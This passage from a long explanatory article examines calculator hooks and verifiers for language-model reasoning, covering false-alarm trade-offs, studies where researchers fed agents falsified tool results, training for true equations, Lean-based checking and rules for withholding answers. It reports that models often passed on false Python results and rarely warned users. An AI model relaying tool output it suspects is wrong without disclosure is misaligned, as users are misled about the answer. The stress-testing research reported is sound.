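| False alarms survived, φ_safe | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Odds without checking, γ/δ | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Odds with checking, b/(1 − a) | 17.5 | 253 |
| Long-run share right, plain → checked | 71.4% → 94.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |

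For hard arithmetic, the calculation is

a = 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9792

b = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365.

Checking raises the share of correct solutions by 23 percentage points. Five-step solutions, about the length of a school problem, improve less, from 91% to 95% correct, because they have few steps where an error can occur.

For easy arithmetic, a is 0.998025 and b is 0.5. The loss is only 0.3 points, but the share of wrong solutions nearly quadruples. Interventions fix errors no more often than the model does by itself, so flagging a real error doesn't help. At each step, false alarms turn about 0.15% of correct solutions wrong, three times as many as the model's own errors do.

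The checker's flags are also much less reliable in the easy case. Out of 1,000 steps in the hard case, it flags about 38 when the solution is wrong and nine when it is right. In the easy case, it flags about three when the solution is wrong and 50 when it is right.

### How many false alarms are too many?

Rearranging the condition for benefit gives the highest false-alarm rate at which checking still breaks even:

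highest false-alarm rate = δβ(φ_fix − γ) / (γ(1 − δ − φ_safe)).

This applies when a false alarm is more likely than carrying on to spoil a correct solution. The numerator is multiplied by the slip rate, δ, so a model that slips half as often can tolerate only about half as many false alarms.

In the hard case, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so even a checker that flagged every right step would raise the long-run share of right solutions from 71% to 78%. In the easy case, the limit is zero because φ_fix equals γ. If interventions repaired 90% of slips, which seems plausible when a message contains the correct result, the limit would rise to just under 1%.

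A careful calculator check might well raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of calculations. In the engineering test by Gull and colleagues, the program flagged only about 0.2% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's calculations, and that figure includes the real errors. But a program that rejected every ordinary rounding or percentage could easily exceed 1%.

The other remedy is to make false alarms less harmful. Bhat and colleagues' proof for solutions of a fixed length rests on two differences:

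a − (1 − δ) = (1 − β′)(φ_safe − (1 − δ))

b − γ = β(φ_fix − γ).

If neither is negative, a checked solution is at least as likely as a plain one to be right after the next step, whether it is right or wrong now. If a right solution is also more likely to stay right than a wrong one is to recover, this advantage carries over from step to step. This is why milder wording is used to try to raise φ_safe.

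For easy arithmetic, though, φ_safe would have to reach 99.95%. To show that with 95% confidence, an experiment would need about 6,000 false alarms with no spoiled solutions. The probe experiment by Sun, Stolfo and Sachan had 22 false alarms, and the model kept its right answer after all of them.

### What the chain leaves out

The chain overstates what a calculator can do in one respect. It gives the checker a new chance to detect a wrong solution at every step, but a calculator usually gets only one. In the leaflet problem, 47 × 386 = 18,042 is false, but the later lines pass because they are correct calculations with the wrong number. If the checker has one chance at each slip and only the model can fix it after that, the long-run share of right solutions in the hard case is about 78%, so checking raises the share by six points instead of 23.

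The chain also assumes that the probabilities never change. False alarms probably cluster, because a model that writes one percentage in a way the program misreads will tend to write others the same way. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a solution with ten calculations has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent. If the hook limits the number of rollbacks (Elimelech and colleagues allow three), false alarms can also use them up before the model makes a real error.

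Bhat and colleagues estimated the probabilities from real runs, but for two rules in a telecom customer-service test rather than for arithmetic. Without checking, an agent that had been following a rule broke it at the next step 45% of the time and never recovered. The checker caught every violation without a false alarm, and every intervention worked. From these rates, the chain predicts that checking will raise the long-run share of compliant states from zero to 69%. The measured share rose from 62% to 100%.

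Bhat and colleagues point out that the episodes were short, so only the direction of the change should match. The test also had no false alarms, so it couldn't measure φ_safe, the probability that matters most for easy arithmetic.

### When the model ignores a correct result

A low φ_fix can mean that the model received good information and didn't use it. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained with reinforcement learning to run Python, including ToRL, SimpleTIR and ReTool. The models attempted problems from competitions and other difficult mathematics tests.

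In one problem, the model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18.

A language model reviewed more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between the reasoning and the code's output. It found them in 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, and in more than half of the conflicts, the model that wrote the solution followed its reasoning instead of the output. Xu and colleagues then examined four models on four sets of problems. For every combination of model and problem set, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result.

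That is a share of errors, so for a model that solves 80% of problems, it would mean at least three lost answers in every 100. The instructions may also have encouraged some of this behavior, since SimpleTIR's prompt describes the output as "only auxiliary" and lets the model choose whether to rely on it.

Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the model's confidence in its code. For each token of the code, a program takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token at that point. It then calculates the geometric mean:

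confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A single doubtful token can noticeably lower a program's confidence. If a 20-token program has 19 tokens at 99% probability and one at 50%, its confidence is 0.957, just below the threshold of 0.96.

Above the threshold, the method adds a sentence in the model's voice saying that the model should believe the result. Below it, the sentence tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning. Average accuracy across five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tested. ReTool-32B gained the most, going from 61.7% to 69.2%. The four 7-billion-parameter models improved most on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems.

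Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the model always accepted the result. Code that Python runs correctly may still calculate the wrong thing, much as a hook may parse a line incorrectly.

### When the model accepts a faulty result

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite failure, relying on a faulty tool, by giving 14 models false results. One experiment used 300 calculations, with 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The models could run Python, but a hidden program altered every number in the output.

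The alteration multiplied or divided the result by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.1, the product 18,142 might come back as 19,956.2 or −19,956.2. The factor stayed the same within each problem, so repeating the calculation gave the same wrong number.

| | Solved without Python | Gave the false result | Gave the false result on problems it could solve unaided |
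|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.3% | 23.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Average of all 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

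Being able to do the arithmetic did little to keep a model from giving the false result. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.7 Flash were about equally accurate without Python, but GPT-5.4 nano gave the false result seven times as often.

The models accepted false calculator results more often when the errors were plausible. They accepted 56.3% of false results with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They accepted false results in 13% of additions and 57% of logarithms, which are harder to estimate. Even when the results were off by a factor of between about 2 and 101, the models accepted 24.5% of them.

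Models accepted false results less often in word problems. On 871 questions from GSM-Hard, seven models accepted an average of 21.5% of false results. None of the false results had a reversed sign, which would have made the error easier to notice. Gemma 4 12B accepted 1.7%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted 36.4%.

The models sometimes identified the error. In cases Yang and colleagues examined where two reasoning versions of Qwen3 had given the false result, the reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Yet across all 14 models, only 1.6% of the answers that repeated a false Python result included a warning to the user about it.

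### Does the source of the number matter?

Yang and colleagues also put the same false numbers in the user's question instead of the Python output. On average, six models accepted 1.8% of the false numbers when they appeared in the question, compared with 40.2% when they appeared in the Python output.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. When Python was available, the prompt told the models to use it to solve the problem, so a model that followed its instructions closely had a reason to report the result. The models could also run code in only one of the two versions. Even so, the gap suggests that the effect of a hook's message could depend heavily on how it is presented. Elimelech and colleagues use a message in the model's own voice, which is neither a tool result nor a statement by the user. Yang and colleagues didn't test that form.

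The tests included three extra instructions. "Compare" told the model to check the result against its own knowledge and any value it could work out independently. "Verify" told it to resolve a conflict by calculating in a substantially different way. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting values to the user.

| Average of six models | Right answers with correct results | False results accepted |
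|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 99.9% | 38.6% |

Compare and Verify both helped without making the models reject correct results, but most of the problem remained. Verify worked better for GPT-5.4 nano, cutting its rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Compare worked better for GPT-5.4 mini, cutting its rate from 48.8% to 23.7%.

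Requiring a review may work better than leaving the choice to the model. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, falsified one tool result in each of 31 fairly easy problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 100% to 81.5%. When the program made them reconsider before submitting, both scored 100%. When they had a way to verify results but didn't have to use it, they scored between 79% and 85%.

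The required review made each model distrust a correct result in one of the 31 unaltered problems, but neither model got a problem wrong because of it. The test was lenient, because a model that repeated the call received the true result, while a real checker that misreads a line will usually misread it again.

The two kinds of failure are compatible, since a model may trust a tool too much in one setting and too little in another. Xu and colleagues studied long solutions to difficult problems, where the model's code was often wrong and skepticism made sense. Yang and colleagues mostly gave models single calculations, where the code was almost certainly right and the only fault was one the researchers had planted.

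### Silent correction or a message?

The model can't ignore a silent correction, but the correction also puts the checker's mistakes into the solution. If the checker reads the 20% in 100 − 20% = 80 as 0.2, a silent correction changes 80 to 99.8, and the model continues from there. A message would give the model a chance to clarify that the 20% is 20% of 100.

The better method depends on how many of the flags are real errors. Suppose a silent correction leaves the solution right after 98% of real errors but only 10% of false alarms, while a message does so after 50% and 97%. If s is the share of flags that are real, silent correction is better when

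0.98s + 0.10(1 − s) > 0.50s + 0.97(1 − s).

This holds when s is above 64%. If the message also contains the correct result and the model fixes 90% of real errors, silent correction is better only when s is above 92%. These success rates are invented, but they show that silent correction needs a very accurate checker once models respond well to messages. In the engineering test, about 90% of the flags experts reviewed were real slips.

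Messages also make the checker's mistakes easier to notice than silent corrections do. A mistaken silent correction inserts a plausible wrong value without warning. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), AI agents treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in only 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% for an explicit tool error.

If a message includes a wrong number, the model can still be misled into copying it. A message that only prompts the model to redo the line avoids this risk. A hook could include the result for simple calculations such as 47 × 386, where a misreading is unlikely, and leave it out for lines with percentages, units or rounded values.

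The model must also be able to keep a correct line when the checker flags it. Elimelech and colleagues' rule against checking the same equation twice allows this, perhaps unintentionally, because the model can repeat 100 − 20% = 80 after the checker's message without being checked again.

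## How far can reasoning be trusted once its arithmetic has been checked?

Passing the check shows that the two sides of a calculation, as the program read them, match to the required precision, but not that the calculation belongs in the solution. Here are three wrong solutions to the leaflet problem, where the right answer is 8,321 leaflets per depot.

| | Wrong operation | Number miscopied between lines | Wrong answer reported |
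|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 47 × 386 = 18,142 | 47 × 386 = 18,142 | 47 × 386 = 18,142 |
| Line 2 | 18,142 + 1,500 = 19,642 | 18,412 − 1,500 = 16,912 | 18,142 − 1,500 = 16,642 |
| Line 3 | 19,642 ÷ 2 = 9,821 | 16,912 ÷ 2 = 8,456 | 16,642 ÷ 2 = 8,321 |
| Answer given | 9,821 | 8,456 | 8,231 |

All nine equations are true, so a calculator passes every line. In the first solution, the model adds the spoiled leaflets instead of subtracting them, and detecting that requires understanding the problem. In the second, it swaps two digits when it copies 18,142 into line 2. A program could detect that by tracking where each number came from, but not by testing each line separately. In the third, comparing the answer with the last line would reveal the mismatch.

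### True equations and right answers

A model can learn to write far more true equations without getting more answers right. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call their training method verifiable process supervision. They tested it mainly on chess, but also on GSM8K. The model first imitates solutions in a fixed format, so that a program can find each equation with simple rules. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

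reward = format score + answer score + λ × reasoning score,

where λ sets how much the reasoning counts. For GSM8K, the reasoning score combines the share of equations that are true with whether the final answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning. The training gives more weight to whichever of the two the model is doing worse on.

| Model and training | Right answers | True equations | Answer matches reasoning |
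|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, rewarded for answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, rewarded for both | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, imitation only | 52.8% | 66.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, rewarded for answers | 72.1% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, rewarded for both | 72.2% | 97.4% | 95.8% |

Between the last two rows, the share of true equations rises from 61.8% to 97.4%, while accuracy rises by 0.1 points. The model in the last row still gets 28% of its answers wrong. If its solutions contain four equations on average, 100 solutions have about ten false equations in total, so at least 17 of the 28 wrong answers come from solutions whose equations are all true.

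About 38% of the equations from the model in the row above are false, but only 28% of its answers are wrong. Unless its wrong solutions are much longer than its right ones, many solutions that reach the right answer must contain false equations.

A hook might still improve accuracy even though this training didn't, because a hook corrects a number the model is about to use, whereas the training changes how the model writes in general. A model rewarded for true equations might also learn to write easier ones, and the GSM8K results don't show how many equations each model wrote.

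The chess experiments suggest that rewarding sound reasoning also makes a model's answer depend more on its written steps, which makes checking those steps more useful. Kim and colleagues changed the chances of winning that a model had written for its candidate moves, to see whether it would then choose a different move. The model switched moves in 93.6% of positions after training that rewarded both its reasoning and its chosen move, but in only 41.5% after training that rewarded the chosen move alone.

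### Errors that rounding hides

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found right answers with faulty arithmetic in another kind of problem. They trained Qwen2.5 models on questions about ten linked yes-or-no variables. The model must work out the probability of one variable after someone observes or changes another, and an answer counts as right if it is within 0.01 of the true value after rounding.

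Another model, o4-mini, looked for errors in 80 solutions to each type of question. On two of the three types, many solutions from the larger models contained arithmetic errors but still counted as right, probably because of the rounding. One solution printed in the paper gives 0.22 × 0.51 as 0.1112 instead of 0.1122, so its final probability is 0.5179 instead of 0.5189. Both round to 0.52, so a calculator hook would have interrupted this solution to fix an error that didn't change the rounded answer.

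Many other solutions copied every probability correctly but were still wrong, often because of a faulty derivation, such as treating two linked variables as independent. On the most complex questions about observed variables, o4-mini found derivation errors in 90% of the trained 7-billion-parameter model's solutions and 74% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. These percentages are rough, since the first author agreed with o4-mini on only 25 of 30 sample judgments about derivations and 23 of 30 about arithmetic.

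A calculator would catch even fewer of the errors in competition mathematics. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), experts read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 problems that ask for a final answer. The models got 117 answers right, but the experts found the reasoning sound in only 58 of those. Across all the solutions with flawed reasoning, including proofs, the main fault was a logical fallacy in 59.8% and a guess in 34.1%. Calculation errors, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities together made up the remaining 6%.

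### What counts as a calculation error?

In one task at FinReason Cup 2026, a financial reasoning competition, a system reads a company's financial filing and returns two values for an item, the one the company reported and the one implied by the filing's own calculation rules. The judge checks the format first, then the reported value, then the calculated value, and labels the case by the first fault it finds. A "calculation error" is therefore any case where the judge accepts the reported value and rejects the calculated one.

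Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, showed that most of the errors counted as calculation errors in the best entries can't be arithmetic slips. Three accounting rules generated the cases, and one of them flags amounts that should not be negative. For that rule, the expected correction is the same number with the opposite sign, so a system that has picked the right amount has nothing left to calculate.

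The argument needs only the published scores. One of the two joint winners made 15 errors on 680 cases, of which 13 were calculation errors and two had other labels. Fourteen of the 15 errors fell on cases from the sign rule. At most two of those 14 can have had other labels, so at least 12 were calculation errors. In general,

calculation errors on sign cases ≥ all errors on sign cases − all errors with other labels.

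For the other winner, this gives at least 14 − 3 = 11 out of 12. The lower limit is above zero for 22 of the 23 ranked entries, and for nine of them it is at least half of the calculation errors.

The argument depends on the sign rule working the same way in the test cases, whose answers are not public. That assumption seems safe, because the rule worked this way in all 110 of its practice cases and its purpose implies that it should.

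These errors can arise in two ways. The judge, itself a language model, may have accepted a wrong reported value, so that a misread filing was counted as a calculation error. Or the system may have added up the item's components when it should have changed the sign, in which case the sum could be correct and a calculator would not reveal the mistake. Adding a calculator to the system could fix at most one of the 13 calculation errors, even though their share of the 15 errors might make it seem a reasonable step.

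### Recomputing some steps and judging the rest

Some systems try to check the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, have a model translate a finished solution into something close to a computer program. For the leaflet problem, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A model reads only the question and lists its facts and constraints, such as 47 crates and 1,500 spoiled leaflets. It doesn't see the solution, so it can't adjust the facts to suit a mistake.
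2. A second call translates the solution into small steps, each of which names the facts and earlier steps it uses.
3. A program recomputes the calculation steps from the stored values and tests any constraints that it can evaluate.
4. A model judges the other steps, such as deductions, and whether the conclusion follows.
5. If anything fails, the original model gets a report on the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

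Because the system stores the values, it could detect the number miscopied between lines. If step 1 stores the total as 18,142 and step 2 subtracts 1,500 from it, the result can't be 16,912. But the system could still miss the wrong operation. The program tests only whether total + spoiled equals 19,642, which it does, and the model that judges the conclusion is told to assume that the earlier steps are valid. To catch this error, the system would need a constraint such as "the depots can't receive more leaflets than the printer packed".

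*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks selected steps with Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs. The model writes its solution in ordinary language and pauses at steps it marks as important. A second model translates the claim into Lean, and the result is translated back into ordinary language so that a model can check whether the meaning has changed. A third model then tries to prove both the claim and its opposite. The original model receives a report that the claim was proved, disproved or left unsettled. Later checks can use the proved claims as assumptions.

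Both systems raised scores on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems.

| System | Model writing the solution | Problems solved, plain → checked |
|---|---|---|
| VeryTrace | Llama 3.3 70B | 1 → 8 |
| VeryTrace | Qwen3-Next-80B, instruction version | 16 → 24 |
| VeryTrace | Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning version | 25 → 27 |
| HERMES | Qwen3-8B | 6 → 9 |
| HERMES | o3-mini | 19 → 26 |
| HERMES | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 → 21 |

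Some of these gains are large, but they don't all come from exact checks. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B did all the translating and judging in VeryTrace, so Llama got feedback from a model that could solve 25 of the problems by itself. When that model checked its own solutions, it solved only two more problems, which could be chance. Ospanov and colleagues limited each problem to 8,192 tokens, which probably lowered the plain scores on such hard problems.

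Zhong and colleagues also tried replacing the exact checks in VeryTrace with a model's judgment. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B then solved 25 AIME problems instead of 27. In the largest of three robot-planning tests, its success rate fell from 82% to 77%. Exact checks seem to help, although these differences are small too.

### What the proof checker can't settle

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a proved claim is about as certain as a claim can be. But the certainty applies only to the claim as written in Lean. For example, Lean can prove that 18,142 + 1,500 = 19,642, but that total is not the number of leaflets the depots receive.

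Human experts compared a sample of the Lean statements with the original steps and judged 86% of the translations faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. The prover also found proofs for only 87% and 76% of the translated steps, respectively. The steps it couldn't settle most often involved geometry, for which Lean's library has far fewer existing results than for algebra. The model also selects which steps to send, so an error in a step it rates as unimportant never reaches Lean.

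How much VeryTrace relies on a model's judgment depends on the subject. On AIME, a program handled 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps but only 10.8% of the constraint checks. On CLUTRR, a test that asks how two people in a story are related, the figures were 2.8% and 0.8%. The system raised the reasoning version's score on CLUTRR from 36% to 70%, but a method that simply has the model ask itself verification questions did equally well.

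### How much does a pass tell you?

If the hook never flags an answer, that answer is somewhat more likely to be right. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags. Then

chance that an unflagged answer is right = a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c)).

The table assumes a model that is right 95% of the time and a checker that flags 5% of right answers.

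| Wrong answers flagged | Unflagged answers that are right | Flagged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| 30% | 96.3% | 76.0% |
| 70% | 98.4% | 57.6% |

The first row is plausible for problems where most errors are in the set-up, and for those problems a pass adds almost nothing to what the user already knew about the model. The last row is close to the highest coverage that Elimelech and colleagues measured. Even at that coverage, most flagged answers are right, because the model makes so few errors.

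A checker that also checks the reasoning can catch more faulty solutions than one that checks only the arithmetic, but it also rejects more sound ones. On a set of GSM8K solutions with expert labels, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. If 95% of a model's solutions were sound and these rates held, 99.4% of the accepted solutions would be sound. But VeryTrace would reject about 15% of all solutions, and about seven in ten of those would be sound.

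### When to withhold an answer

Where errors have serious consequences, a system can withhold its answer if a check fails and the model can't fix the problem. *F-DACE* (2026) describes an example in retail analysis. A language model explains the results, but an ordinary program determines whether there is any advice to give. If the analysis ended in an error or found no solution, and the model's answer omits this, the program replaces the answer with a refusal.

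Whether to withhold depends on what a wrong answer costs. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives a rule for mathematical answers. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and no answer cost λ. Then the system should withhold its best answer when

chance that the answer is right ≤ 1 − λ.

In the middle row of the table, flagged answers are right 76% of the time. Withholding them is worthwhile only if λ is at most 0.24, which means that a wrong answer is at least about four times as bad as no answer. That is easily true for a medicine dose and probably false for homework. The same rule applies to unflagged answers, which are wrong 3.7% of the time in that row. If a wrong answer is more than about 27 times as bad as no answer, someone would have to check the set-up as well as the arithmetic before releasing an unflagged answer.

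The table groups all flagged answers together. A flagged answer is probably safer if the model has since corrected the faulty line than if the last check failed, so a system should estimate the error rate for each case separately. Its developers should also publish both how many questions it answers and how many of those answers are wrong, since a system can easily lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports both figures for scientific reasoning.

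### A record of what the program tested

A hook can produce a record of its checks at almost no extra cost. That is useful to an auditor, who can then concentrate on what the program didn't test. For a faulty solution to the leaflet problem, the record might look like this:

| Text from the model | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| 47 × 386 = 18,042 | False. The hook changed the result to 18,142. |
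| 18,142 + 1,500 = 19,642 | True. The program did not test whether addition was right. |
| Half of that is 9,821 | Not read. |

The first entry matters most with silent repairs, because the finished text no longer contains the error. If the hook misread the line, the mistake could be discovered only from the record. The third entry keeps calculations that the program couldn't read separate from those that passed. *CORE* (2026) describes a system that searches for solutions and likewise keeps "unknown" steps separate from confirmed ones.

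A short label such as "arithmetic checked" leaves out all of this, and readers may take it to mean that the answer is correct. None of these studies tested how readers respond to such a label, but the GSM8K results show how it could mislead them. The two versions of Qwen3-0.6B-Base trained by reinforcement learning were wrong equally often. A reader who checked a few lines with a calculator would soon find errors in the work of the version rewarded only for answers and become suspicious, but would find almost every line correct in the other version's work. Checking removes arithmetic slips that might have warned the reader but leaves errors in how the problem was set up.

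A more accurate label would state how many calculations the program checked and corrected, and what it did not check: "The program recomputed two of the three calculations and corrected one. It did not check whether they were the right calculations for the question."

### When plain generation is the better choice

A hook has little to offer when the reasoning contains few calculations. In a story about family relationships, a legal argument or a geometric proof, nearly all the errors that matter are of a kind that a calculator can't see. If 10% of answers are wrong, the checker can read 2% of those errors, and the model recovers from half of them, the gain is

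10% × 2% × 50% = 0.1 points,

or one extra right answer in 1,000. A single false alarm that spoils a right answer in those 1,000 would cancel it. Such text can easily cause false alarms, because it contains dates, section numbers and loosely written equations that were never meant as sums.

The calculator hook might also give readers confidence in an argument that nobody has checked. It is less useful if the user needs only a rounded estimate, because many arithmetic errors won't change the estimate.

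A document that is mostly prose may still contain a few sums worth checking, such as the damages in a legal claim. The program can recompute those after the model has finished and list any that don't match, without changing how the model writes the rest.
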